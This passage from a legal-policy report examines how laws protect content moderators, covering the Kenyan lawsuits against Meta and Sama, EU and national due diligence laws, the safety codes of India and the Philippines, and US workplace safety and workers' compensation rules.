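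A country may also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. It must first consult employers' and workers' organisations, and later explain the exclusion to the ILO. Where practicable, it must gradually extend the Convention to the excluded groups. A government could try to exclude websites for small online tasks by arguing that their clients and operators are abroad, but it would find it much harder to describe all self-employed platform workers as a limited category.

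### Ratification

No country appears to have ratified Convention No. 193 as of early December 2026. The convention enters into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification, so it is unlikely to bind any country before December 2027. For each country that ratifies later, it will take effect 12 months after ratification.

Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, a law firm's analysis, predicts that dozens of countries will ratify the convention, including some in the EU, but that the United States probably will not. The large vote in favour makes this plausible, but many governments vote for ILO conventions and do not ratify them for years. The ILO's constitution requires member states to put a new convention before their parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, which in this case means by June 2027. They have no duty to ratify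 it.

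## The platform's responsibility for a contractor's workers: Kenya's lawsuits and European due diligence laws

Convention No. 193 leaves each country to divide responsibilities between a platform and its intermediary. Moderators in Nairobi have already asked Kenya's courts to hold Meta responsible under existing law for conditions at its contractors. The courts have let two cases against Meta go ahead but have tried neither, and no ruling that Meta was the moderators' employer remains in force. European due diligence laws instead require large companies to look for and reduce human rights abuses at their suppliers, whoever employs the workers.

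### Motaung's petition

Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi to moderate Facebook content for Sama. In May 2022 he petitioned Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court against Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish. According to Nothias, a researcher at New York University, he alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* adds that he earned about $2.20 an hour and that the job adverts did not warn applicants about beheadings or child abuse. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta did not comment directly on the lawsuit but had previously said that it took its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

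Meta asked the court to remove it from the case, arguing that it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya. Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023. Nothias writes that Motaung's lawyers had successfully argued that Meta was a party to the employment contract. The passages that the Court of Appeal later quoted in Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) support a narrower reading. Motaung had not obtained permission to serve court papers abroad, and the judge let him correct this instead of striking out the claim. He received permission in January 2024.

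### The dismissed moderators and the order for psychiatric care

In January 2023 Sama told its moderators that it was leaving content moderation, where Meta was its only client. About 260 people were to lose their jobs. In March, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the Luxembourg company that took over the work. The number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. They allege that the redundancies were a sham to punish moderators for Motaung's case, and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

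Sama replied that it had decided to focus on labelling data for AI. Majorel said it set its own recruitment criteria. Meta said it had no role in Sama's redundancies or in a contractor's hiring.

Justice Nduma Nderi held in April 2023 that the court could hear the case. On 2 June, in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was only its agent. He ordered that, until the trial, the companies keep the moderators employed, protect the migrants among them from deportation and provide proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling".

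Ongaya reached these findings with little evidence from two of the defendants. He excluded Meta's affidavit because its notarisation had a future date, and Majorel's affidavits because the advocate who witnessed them had no practising certificate for that year.

Meta and the moderators agreed to mediation in August 2023, but it collapsed on 16 October (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). The moderators' lawyers accused Meta of ignoring their requests for mental health care and compensation. They also asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, which it declined to do in December (Malalo and Holland, 2023, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*).

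### The Court of Appeal's two judgments

On 20 September 2024 the same three appeal judges ruled for the moderators in one judgment and for the companies in another.

In the first, the judges dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction in both cases. They said that only a trial can settle whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether it employed the moderators and whether the alleged violations took place there, because these are questions of fact. Meta therefore has to defend both cases, but it can still win on each of these points.

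The second judgment, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". He had decided disputed facts before hearing the evidence, and his orders gave the moderators much of what the trial was supposed to decide. He had ordered psychiatric care, for example, but the judges said the illnesses and their cause were in dispute.

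Some accounts mention only the first judgment. Nothias, for example, describes the appeal as a significant blow to Meta and cites the order for psychiatric care without mentioning that the court had cancelled it. A lawyer arguing that a platform employs its contractor's moderators can use Ongaya's reasoning but can no longer cite his ruling as authority.

### Where the cases stand

Capital FM (2026) reported that Nderi postponed rulings in both cases that were due on 12 February 2026. Naftali Wambalo, one of the petitioners, said the continued delay added to their psychological harm. In April the court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and told Sama and Meta to respond to it, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said this opened the way to a full hearing. As of early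 December 2026, neither case appears to have reached trial, and Motaung has waited more than four and a half years.

Meta also faces a case in Kenya's High Court over hate speech during the war in Ethiopia. The case concerns harm to the public rather than to moderators, but Meta raised the same objection, and the court rejected it in April 2025. The parties were due back in court on 12 November, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

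### The evidence about the work

The moderators and Sama disagree about nearly all the facts an inspector would check. One moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, applied for what she thought was a call centre job. She said in her affidavit that moderators had to handle each item in 60 seconds or less and complete 500 to 1,000 items a day. For videos, they watched the first and last 15 seconds.

Sama replied that it put no pressure on anyone to finish within 60 seconds and that 1,000 items a day would have taken her about 16 hours. That calculation assumes a full minute per item, but she said 60 seconds was the maximum. A moderator averaging 29 seconds an item could finish 1,000 in eight hours, and other moderators report deciding at about that speed. An Ethiopian moderator gave Hellerstein a slower figure of 60 to 70 seconds, so the pace may have varied between queues.

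Sama also said that it screened recruits for resilience, provided tools to blur and mute content, and had counsellors available around the clock, with a scheduled session every two weeks. Its insurance covered up to 50,000 shillings (about $360 at the time) of outpatient treatment. The moderators said that the counsellors were not psychologists or psychiatrists and that the insurance paid for too little treatment.

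There was little medical evidence at first. Judge Ongaya had only one report, in which a psychiatrist diagnosed Lemma with insomnia, linked it to her changing hours of sleep and recommended day shifts. The report was evidence that the rota had harmed her, but it did not clearly show that the videos had. Ongaya nevertheless treated it as proof that moderation had made someone mentally ill.

The moderators later filed much more medical evidence. The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of them and found that many still had signs of PTSD or major depression about a year after they had stopped moderating, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. The Guardian, reporting on the filing in December 2024, put the number examined at 144 and said that 81 percent had severe or extremely severe PTSD.

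The choice of who was examined cannot explain such a high figure. The Guardian's numbers work out to about 117 people with severe PTSD, which would be 45 percent of the roughly 260 dismissed moderators even if nobody else was ill. The accuracy of the diagnoses is a more serious question. Kanyanya prepared his reports for a lawsuit, and people seeking compensation have a reason to emphasise their symptoms, though not necessarily to invent them. Questionnaires can also overstate PTSD, as they did in Seattle, so a court should ask how Kanyanya made each diagnosis and whether a second psychiatrist would agree.

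It will be harder to prove what caused the moderators' illnesses than to prove that they are ill. Some of them are refugees from the war shown in the videos they reviewed. Hellerstein's interviewee had been imprisoned and tortured in Ethiopia before he worked for Sama, where he recognised friends among the victims in a video of a massacre. Another possible cause is the dismissal itself, which also put many moderators at risk of losing their right to stay in Kenya. Examinations before and after hiring would help to separate these causes, but Sama never arranged them, or at least has not relied on any in its defence.

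The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reported that the moderators each want 50 million shillings for mental distress and 20 million for unfair labour practices. With other claims, their claims total 25.9 billion shillings, or 140 million per person.

### Ways to hold Meta liable

The moderators could win something from Meta without proving that it was their employer, because they have several arguments that depend on different facts.

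| Argument | Facts that support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta was the employer and Sama its agent | Meta's software assigned the work, measured it and supplied the figures behind performance pay | The written contracts are with Sama, which accepts that it was the employer |
| Meta controlled the work, so it is liable for harm from it | Meta chose the content, the rules and the targets | Sama says that its own managers supervised the moderators |
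| Meta violated constitutional rights | The working conditions, and the alleged instruction not to hire from Sama | Meta says that Kenya's constitution does not bind a foreign company |
| Meta occupied a digital workplace | Moderators could do the work only in Meta's review system | Safety law defines an occupier by "actual occupation" |

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, and includes that person's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". Ongaya reasoned that Meta owned the work, set the standards and paid for it through Sama. The moderators said Meta's system recorded how long they spent in the toilet. Ongaya relied on a 2006 English case, *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*, in which the court recognised an employment relationship even though an agency stood between the worker and the company. English courts have since said they will imply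 an employment contract in such cases only when it is necessary to explain the arrangement. Majorel's lawyer argued similarly in Kenya that there is no need to imply an employer when Sama already admits to being one.

The outsourcing structure also helps Meta. By Sama's account, Meta hired Sama's American parent company, which subcontracted the work to the Kenyan company. Meta and the Kenyan company had no direct contract.

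The second argument avoids this problem because it does not require a contract. Mutemi cited a 2005 Court of Appeal decision, *C.P.C. Industrial Products v Kosgei*, for the principle that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work injures someone. This principle fits the dispute better because Meta could be liable for setting a dangerous target even though Sama hired, paid and managed the moderators. The moderators would have to show that the target, or something else under Meta's control, caused their illness.

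Kenya's constitution gives everyone the right to fair labour practices, and its Bill of Rights binds private companies as well as the state. The moderators argue that Meta can breach these rights without being their employer. If Meta did tell Majorel to reject people from Sama, that would be Meta's own act, and it could not blame the contractor.

The contracts between Meta and the outsourcing companies could largely determine whether Meta counts as the moderators' employer. Ongaya contrasted the case with a 2022 judgment in which the outsourcing agreement presented in court showed that the contractor was the only employer. Meta had not produced such an agreement, and he counted that against Meta. Meta's position at trial would be stronger if its contract gave Sama real control over staffing and pace rather than letting Meta dictate them. The Catalan High Court has asked for Meta's contracts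 in the Barcelona dismissals for a similar reason.

### What Kenya's safety statute requires

Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 does not mention content moderation, but its general duties are broad enough to cover it. Occupiers, a term that includes employers, must ensure the safety, health and welfare of everyone working in their workplaces. They must provide safe systems of work, assess risks, take preventive measures and have the workplace audited at least once a year. A workplace with 20 or more employees needs a safety committee. The Act defines bodily injury to include injury to health.

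Sama clearly had these duties at its Nairobi office. Ongaya held that Meta had them too, as the owner and occupier of a "digital workspace". That reading stretches the Act, which defines an owner as the person who receives the rent for premises, but it would put the duties on the company that can change the review tool and the quota. A trial court could adopt the reading again, but parliament could establish it with much more certainty by amending the definition.

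The Act is weakest on psychological hazards. It requires the government's safety director to study "psychological factors" and develop safe exposure levels, but those levels apply to toxic materials and harmful physical agents. Rules from 2005 require medical examinations for workers exposed to listed hazards, but the list does not cover digital work. As in the EU, no rule limits how many violent videos a moderator may watch.

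The labour minister could fix part of this without a new Act. Section 103 allows the minister to require medical examinations before, during and after employment in any work with a health risk, at the employer's expense and without loss of earnings. Such a rule would supply the medical history missing from the present cases. Ongaya had ordered the authorities to review the law on digital work and report back, but the Court of Appeal cancelled that order along with the others.

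### The bill to protect outsourcing clients

Kenya's government has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, sponsored a Business Laws (Amendment) Bill that would have made the local outsourcing company, rather than its client, liable for workers' claims. Supporters feared that foreign companies would send their work elsewhere if Kenyan courts could hold them liable for a contractor's staff. In December 2024 President William Ruto told an audience that the law had already changed and that nobody would take the outsourcing companies to court again, but the bill was still before parliament. Its protection for clients does not appear to have become law since.

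The concern about jobs is reasonable, since clients can quickly move this work between countries. But the bill would have let moderators sue only the contractor, which has less money than the platform and less control over the pace of work. It might not have ended the existing cases either, because an ordinary statute cannot override the constitutional right to fair labour practices, and the moderators could have argued that the new rule did not apply to earlier events. Gathimba writes that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

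Those jobs proved insecure anyway. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work. It had stopped moderating Facebook content three years earlier.

Muthoni (2026) reported in August, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, that thirty of the dismissed workers had sued Meta and Sama. The headline calls them moderators, but much of the work they describe was labelling images and sound to train AI, including recordings from Meta's smart glasses. One said that he received only sexual content on his first day, and that some of what he labelled showed children. The workers also allege that Sama threatened them over confidentiality after details of the project leaked,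 and then made them redundant. They want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreements void and award them 100 million shillings each, which adds up to 3 billion shillings, not the 3.6 billion claimed. No court has ruled on the allegations.

In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation working on technology in Africa, demanded compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The Lab objects that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their labour stays out of reach. Regulation could change this faster than the courts have, but it would need the support of a government that recently backed the opposite rule.

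### The EU's due diligence directive

European legislators have given some client companies duties towards a contractor's workers without making those companies the workers' employer. Directive (EU) 2024/1760, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to identify harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners, and to prevent or end it. The rights it protects include safe and healthy working conditions and reasonable limits on working hours.

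The EU narrowed the directive in February 2026, before it had applied to any company. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. A non-EU company is covered if its EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion, however many people it employs. Governments have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

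Meta easily exceeds the turnover threshold, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, almost certainly does. The directive also covers Teleperformance, the French outsourcing company that bought Majorel in 2023. Sama is too small to be covered itself, but a covered client's due diligence would include it as a business partner.

Suppose Meta still used a contractor in Nairobi in 2030, and a union there reported that moderators had PTSD and faced a target of 1,000 items a day. Meta would have to take the complaint seriously, assess the risk and consult the people affected. It could require the contractor to provide psychiatric care. But the directive also requires companies to change their own practices where necessary, including how they buy services. If Meta's target caused the harm, Meta would have to reconsider the target and might have to pay the contractor for more staff. A contract clause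 requiring the contractor to protect mental health would not be enough if the target and the price Meta paid made that impossible.

This duty requires appropriate measures but does not guarantee a result. The amended directive lets companies focus on the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, based on information reasonably available to them. A platform could decide that the mines supplying metal for its data centres should come before its moderators. Meta would find that hard to defend in Nairobi, where the problem is already known from two lawsuits and well over a hundred psychiatric examinations, but a platform could defend it more easily in a country where non-disclosure agreements have kept moderators quiet.

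National authorities will enforce the directive, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The 2026 changes removed an EU-wide rule that would have let victims claim damages when a company's failure to comply injured them. A moderator will have to rely on national liability law instead.

### The German and French laws

Two national laws already apply. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act took effect in 2023, and France's duty of vigilance law dates from 2017.

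| Law | Companies covered | Applies from | Damages for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, as amended | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover, or over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU for foreign companies | July 2029 | Only if national law provides them |
| German act | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | 2023, with the present threshold since 2024 | None for a breach of the act itself |
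| French law | Based in France, with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | 2017 | Yes, with proof of fault and causation |

The German act is unusually specific about health at work. The risks it covers include breaches of local safety law that endanger workers, for example through poor training or a lack of measures against "excessive physical and mental fatigue". A moderation quota without proper breaks could be such a risk. But companies must routinely check only their direct suppliers, and must examine indirect ones only when they have concrete indications of a violation. Under the arrangement Sama described, its Kenyan company would probably be an indirect supplier of Meta. The act may not cover Meta, because only employees in Germany count towards its size threshold. In September 2025, the German government proposed abolishing the act's reporting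 duty and keeping fines only for serious breaches.

France's due diligence law applies to Teleperformance, which must publish a plan covering the risks at its subsidiaries around the world, including the former Majorel site in Nairobi. This makes the contractor's parent company responsible for conditions there. The law does not apply to Meta or TikTok, because neither is based in France, so the platform that sets the targets has no duty under it.

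Nobody appears to have won a case for moderators under either law. The closest attempt was a formal notice that UNI Global Union and the French legal organisation Sherpa sent to Teleperformance in July 2019, demanding a better plan for protecting workers' rights. It concerned the company's call centre staff in general, and no judgment followed. A case against the French postal company La Poste suggests what a lawsuit could achieve for moderators. In 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste to map its risks properly and improve its checks on subcontractors, but refused to dictate specific measures. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. A similar order could require Teleperformance to analyse the risks of moderation, but probably not to adopt an exposure limit.

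A Kenyan moderator could seek compensation from Meta's Irish company in a Dublin court, but under EU rules the court would normally apply Kenyan law if the injury occurred in Kenya. The original due diligence directive would have required national courts to apply its liability rules even when foreign law governed the rest of the claim, but the 2026 changes removed that requirement too. If Kenya ever passed a law shielding outsourcing clients from liability, Meta could try to rely on it in Ireland as well.

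## India and the Philippines: general safety codes in two outsourcing countries

Moderators in India and the Philippines, like those in Kenya, rely on safety laws that do not mention their job. Abuel (2024), in *Better in Moderation*, describes the two countries as the leading suppliers of outsourced office work and cites an estimate that India has over 10 percent of the world's moderators. Philippine law requires employers to have a mental health programme but lets them decide most of its content, while India's safety code does not mention mental health.

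### India's safety code

India's *The Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code, 2020* merged 13 older laws on factories, mines, contract labour and other fields. Parliament passed it in 2020, but the government brought it into force only on 21 November 2025, according to the official text from India Code (2020). It applies to most workplaces with ten or more workers, including a typical moderation centre.

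Section 6 requires employers to keep the workplace free from hazards that are likely to cause "injury or occupational disease" and, as far as is reasonably practicable, to provide a working environment without risk to health. It does not expressly require a risk assessment. A court might infer that duty, since employers need to look for hazards in order to remove them, but inspectors have no mandatory document to request.

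It is unclear whether these duties cover psychological harm. Abuel doubts it, because the surrounding provisions concern physical dangers, and Wolters Kluwer's *OSH, Mental Health & Content Moderation in India* states that the Code includes only physical injury. But the text allows a broader reading. It defines "hazardous" as "involving danger or potential danger", and section 6 refers to health without limiting it to physical health. Section 18 also tells the central government to set standards for "physical, chemical, biological and any other hazards", though an employer could argue that "any other hazards" means only hazards similar to the three named.

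The constitution slightly strengthens moderators' legal case. In *Sukdeb Saha v State of Andhra Pradesh* (2025), the Supreme Court held that mental health is part of the right to life. Singh (2026), in *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation*, calls this a binding precedent that courts must read into labour law. That overstates the ruling's reach, because the case was about students and the court's guidelines were for educational institutions. A 1995 ruling that workers have a fundamental right to health and medical care is more relevant.

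Section 18 lets the Indian government set standards meant to ensure that no employee suffers "material impairment of health", even with regular exposure to a hazard. The standards may specify how employers monitor that exposure and which medical tests they pay for. The government could therefore limit moderators' exposure to violent videos without a new act of parliament, but it does not appear to have issued any standard on psychological hazards.

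The only legal limit on how much material a moderator views is the limit on working time, normally eight hours a day and six days a week. Singh reports that some workers view up to 800 images and videos daily, which would fit within an eight-hour shift at 36 seconds each.

The Code also provides for free annual health examinations, but only for groups of employees that the government chooses. In its rules of May 2026, the central government chose people aged 40 or over in docks, mines and construction, according to Anhad Law's *Notified Occupational Safety, Health And Working Conditions (Central) Rules, 2026* (2026). Outsourcing companies generally come under state rules, so Telangana, for example, could extend the examinations to moderators in Hyderabad.

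State rules could also address misleading recruitment. Singh writes that companies hire people as "data processors", and that these workers learn only after signing that they will be classifying child abuse material. The central rules require an appointment letter to specify the nature of the duties. A similar state rule would make a vague letter a breach, but a worker who receives the letter on the first day may already have left another job.

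### The threshold of 50 contract workers

The Code's threshold of 50 contract workers applies only to its part on contract labour. An employer with 12 moderators already has the general duties in section 6. Wolters Kluwer wrongly treats the threshold as the point at which the Code starts to protect moderators.

The contract labour rules also help moderators less than their name suggests. Suppose an outsourcing company in Hyderabad has 200 permanent moderators and takes on 60 more through a staffing agency. The definition of contract labour excludes a contractor's regular staff, so the permanent moderators fall outside it if they get regular pay rises and social security. The 60 agency workers are contract labour. Their "principal employer" is whoever supervises and controls the workplace, which is most naturally the outsourcing company rather than the foreign platform that sends it the videos.

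A principal employer must provide welfare facilities, such as washing areas, first aid and, in larger workplaces, a canteen, and must pay any wages the contractor fails to pay. The central rules add a committee that must deal with contract workers' complaints, including those about health, within 30 days. None of this makes the principal employer responsible for counselling or the pace of work.

A moderator might argue that the platform is an employer under the Code, whose definition includes whoever has "ultimate control over the affairs of the establishment". A platform that sets the quotas and supplies the software controls much of the work. But the outsourcing company hires the staff, rents the office and may serve several clients, so the argument that the platform has ultimate control over the whole site is weak. It appears untested in India.

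### Indian reviewers who work at home

Singh describes young women in small towns in Jharkhand and Uttar Pradesh who review disturbing images in a bedroom or on a verandah, for a contractor they never meet. The safety code suits them poorly because it defines an establishment as "a place" where ten or more workers are employed. An employee of a company with a large office could argue that she belongs to that establishment even when she works at home, but a self-employed reviewer could not, because employers owe their duties under the code to employees.

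The central government can remove the Code's ten-worker threshold for hazardous activities. If it did this for the review of violent material, the Code would cover small moderation firms but still exclude self-employed people.

Self-employed reviewers may get some protection from the Code on Social Security, which took effect on the same day (Press Information Bureau, *Four Labour Codes Herald Transformational Change*, 2025). It recognises platform workers, who find work through a digital intermediary, and lets the government create accident, health and maternity schemes for them. These intermediaries, known in the law as aggregators, must contribute 1 to 2 percent of their annual turnover. A task website could well be an aggregator. A contractor that recruits on Telegram and sends out the files itself probably is not, because it does not connect workers with clients.

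Singh objects that this recognition makes it easier to treat data workers as independent contractors, and that the Code does not require any cover for trauma. The second criticism matters more for health. A scheme could choose to pay for psychiatric treatment, but only after the reviewer fell ill, and it would not require anyone to make the work safer.

India's rules for online intermediaries (services that host or carry other people's content) do not cover moderators' working conditions either. The 2021 rules require large social networks to keep human oversight of their automated moderation and to publish monthly reports on complaints and removals. The networks do not have to report how many moderators they use or what support moderators receive.

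Amendments in February 2026 cut the time for obeying official removal orders from 36 hours to three. Singh argues that shorter deadlines lead to higher quotas and more exposure, but gives no data. The effect may be small, as with the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content, because an official order already identifies the post.

### What a Philippine employer must have in place

Republic Act 11058, the Philippine safety law of 2018, requires a workplace free from conditions likely to cause death, illness or physical harm. Under its implementing rules, employers must identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and classify their own workplaces as low, medium or high risk. The high-risk list covers work such as mining and construction, so an employer would normally classify a moderation centre as low or medium risk.

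Abuel argues that the Act was written with only physical work in mind. Its examples fit that description, but "illness" is a broad word, and the rules require every safety programme to include mental health services. A stronger criticism is that no official standard names disturbing content as a hazard. An older set of rules limits occupational hazards to chemical, physical, biological and ergonomic ones. Labour department guidelines for call centres cover quotas, night work and abusive customers, but not the content workers have to watch.

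The Mental Health Act, also from 2018, requires employers to develop mental health policies and to support workers who have a mental illness. The labour department's Order 208 of 2020 gives the details. Management and workers' representatives must write the policy together, and the company must:

- provide enough money and staff to run the programme
- train the people responsible for it
- adapt the work of those who need it
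- refer workers who are ill or at risk for appropriate care.

A moderation company could meet most of these requirements with a general programme on stress and stigma. The order sets no exposure limit. It mentions reviewing workloads as a way to address burnout, but Abuel reads this as a recommendation.

The order also offers limited protection against dismissal. An employer may not dismiss someone for a mental health condition unless a public health authority has certified that the condition is so severe that it affects safety and performance. Abuel points out that moderators who fall behind because of the content may still lose their jobs. The certificate requirement protects workers when the employer cites the illness, but the employer can cite missed targets instead, and Philippine courts have accepted dismissals of outsourcing workers over performance metrics.

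Employees who work from home keep more protection in the Philippines than in India. The Philippine safety rules have no ten-worker threshold, and the Telecommuting Act of 2018 entitles home-based employees to the same treatment as colleagues in the office. The safety rules also define a worker as any member of the labour force, "regardless of employment status". This definition does less for freelancers, because a person who takes jobs from a foreign task website has no obvious employer to run the safety programme.

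### The bill that named content moderators

House Bill 8189, the proposed Magna Carta for BPO (business process outsourcing) Workers, would have been the first national law to protect moderators by name. It listed "exposure to obscene and violent content, especially for content moderators" among the sources of stress at work. The bill would have required companies to have a psychologist on site around the clock, and workers would have elected representatives to the safety committee. It also provided for fines or imprisonment.

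The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in June 2025, and no successor appears to have become law. A resident psychologist would have made treatment easier to get, but the passages Abuel describes did not limit how much violent material a moderator could be given.

One existing law, the 2022 act on online child abuse, covers moderators' work. It exempts people from prosecution if they take down abuse material in good faith and report it within 24 hours, but it does not protect their health.

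### One moderator's questions in both countries

The table gives the likely answers for a moderator whom an outsourcing company employs to review violent videos for a foreign platform.

| Question | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Must my employer assess this risk? | Not expressly | Yes, though no rule names disturbing content |
| Must it limit my hours on graphic material? | No | No |
| Must it pay for my treatment? | No general duty | No, it must only refer me |
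| Can I reach the foreign client? | Probably not | Arguable, but untested |

Both countries rely mainly on public insurance for treatment. India's state insurance scheme provides medical care to employees below a wage ceiling, whatever caused the illness. Indian employers may not charge for counselling they offer as a safety measure. Philippine employers must arrange access to counselling, but Abuel notes that it need not be free. Order 208 only encourages employers to include mental health in private insurance.

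Compensation for a work-related illness is harder to get. It depends on a list of diseases in India's Code on Social Security, which omits PTSD. A worker with an unlisted disease has to trace it to a specific accident, which is very difficult when symptoms build up over months. Singh instead blames a schedule in India's safety code that lists 29 diseases, from lead poisoning to silicosis, and no mental disorder, but that schedule only determines which diseases employers and doctors must report.

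Under Philippine law, workers can get compensation for an unlisted illness if they prove that their working conditions increased the risk of it, although Abuel writes that the scheme, too, covers only listed diseases. A moderator with PTSD could already try to prove this with medical evidence. In 2024 the agency that runs the scheme began studying how to recognise mental health conditions, which could make such claims easier.

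Moderators also have a better chance of holding the client liable in the Philippines than in India. Republic Act 11058 places its duties on the employer and on "any person who manages, controls or supervises the work", and makes them jointly liable. A moderator could argue that a platform supervises the work through its software. However, the labour department's general rules on contracting exclude business process outsourcing, which suggests that officials would be reluctant to pursue clients. A lawsuit in either country would also raise the questions about foreign companies that Kenya's courts have yet to settle.

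### Gaps in the text and weak enforcement

Neither country's law sets an exposure limit or gives workers a right to free psychiatric care, so better inspection would not provide either. Abuel recommends following Australia, where the model safety law defines health as both physical and psychological, and the national safety agency lists traumatic material as a hazard. Employers there have to consider how long, how often and how severely workers are exposed. India could adopt a similar rule as a standard under section 18, and the Philippine labour secretary could issue one under the existing Act.

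Other protections are already law but depend on enforcement. Philippine moderation companies must have a mental health programme. The labour department inspects workplaces and can fine an employer that wilfully breaches safety standards up to 100,000 pesos (about $1,700) a day until it complies. But companies report on their own mental health programmes, which Abuel considers the main weakness. An official who reads only the report will not learn that moderators skip counselling to meet a target. House Bill 8189 would have banned self-regulated inspections.

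The Mental Health Act's own penalties apply to discrimination and certain other acts, but not to the lack of a programme. Someone who discriminates against a person with a mental health condition faces six months to two years in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 200,000 pesos, or both.

India's penalties are lower. The general fine under the safety code is 200,000 to 300,000 rupees, and a first offender can usually settle for half the maximum, which is less than $2,000. Inspectors must normally give an employer 30 days to comply before prosecuting. Heavier penalties apply when a breach leads to an accident that causes death or "serious bodily injury". The code defines that injury as permanent physical damage or a fracture, so an employer whose moderators develop PTSD would not face the heavier penalties.

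State inspectors would handle most complaints about Indian moderation centres. They must not tell the employer that a complaint prompted the visit, or reveal who complained without that person's consent. This confidentiality is valuable for moderators who have signed non-disclosure agreements. However, there appears to be no public record of an inspection or prosecution over moderators' mental health in India or the Philippines.

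## The United States: the general duty clause and court settlements

American workplace safety law does not mention content moderation. Its broadest provision, the general duty clause, covers hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", and the agency that enforces it appears never to have used it against a moderation company. American moderators' most specific protections come from the settlements of two class actions, in which Facebook and YouTube agreed to pay people who had worked for their contractors and to improve psychological support. Moderators sued the platforms largely because workers' compensation law prevented them from suing their own employers.

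### The general duty clause

Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, known as the general duty clause, requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency unrelated to EU-OSHA, relies on the clause when it has no specific standard for a hazard. It has none for traumatic material. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause*, the agency must prove four elements. They could apply to an outsourcing company in Texas whose moderators review violent videos as follows:

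| Element | Application to moderation |
|---|---|
| The employer left its employees exposed to a hazard | Easy to prove from the queue |
| The hazard was recognised | Likely, because industry guidance describes it and the company offers counselling |
| It was likely to cause death or serious physical harm | Doubtful, because the main harm is psychological |
| A feasible and useful way to reduce it existed | Likely, for example muting, blurring or removing known copies |

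To meet the third element, OSHA could point to physical consequences. Silbermann, writing on the labour law blog OnLabor as a Harvard law student, describes moderators who collapsed at work or went to hospital with acute anxiety. The agency could also argue that the work can lead to suicide, but it would need evidence that suicide was a likely result.

Lawyers disagree about whether the clause covers psychological harm. The law firm Ogletree writes that OSHA uses it to address psychological risks, while Silbermann doubts that it covers the harm moderators suffer. The clause refers to "physical" harm, which supports Silbermann's view.

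OSHA has used the clause successfully against violence by patients in healthcare. Mondaq's *Workplace Violence and Heat Stress* explains that the commission that hears employers' appeals accepts such violence as a recognised hazard with practical remedies, whereas heat cases are harder to prove. But violence by patients causes physical injury, so the healthcare cases do not help OSHA show that moderation is likely to cause death or serious physical harm, which is the element of the clause that moderation fits worst.

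The agency also could not use the clause against Meta over a contractor's staff. Mondaq's *OSH Law Primer, Part IV* notes that an employer owes this duty only to its own employees, even if it created or controls a hazard that affects another employer's workers. In Britain, a prosecutor can at least argue that the platform owes a duty to moderators it does not employ.

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to stop applying the clause to hazards that are inseparable from the core of certain professional activities, such as live entertainment and sport. OSHA did not list moderation as an example, but an outsourcing company could argue that exposure to violent videos is likewise inseparable from moderators' work. That argument would be weak where software could have removed the video or made it less disturbing.

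Moderators cannot sue under the Act themselves. States may run their own safety programmes with stricter rules. But when Silbermann wrote, apparently before the Facebook settlement, none of the 28 states and territories with such programmes had rules on mental health hazards.

### Workers' compensation and purely mental injury

State workers' compensation schemes pay for treatment and part of an injured employee's wages without proof of fault. In exchange, the employee normally cannot sue the employer for negligence. A moderator in Spain can seek both benefits and damages, but one in California is usually limited to the scheme's benefits. Texas is unusual in letting private employers opt out, but those that do can be sued for negligence.

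States differ on whether the scheme covers a mental illness without a physical injury. The four states in the Facebook settlement have very different rules:

| State | Is a purely mental injury covered? |
|---|---|
| California | Yes, if work was more than half the cause, and normally only after six months in the job |
| Arizona | Only if unexpected, unusual or extraordinary stress at work contributed substantially |
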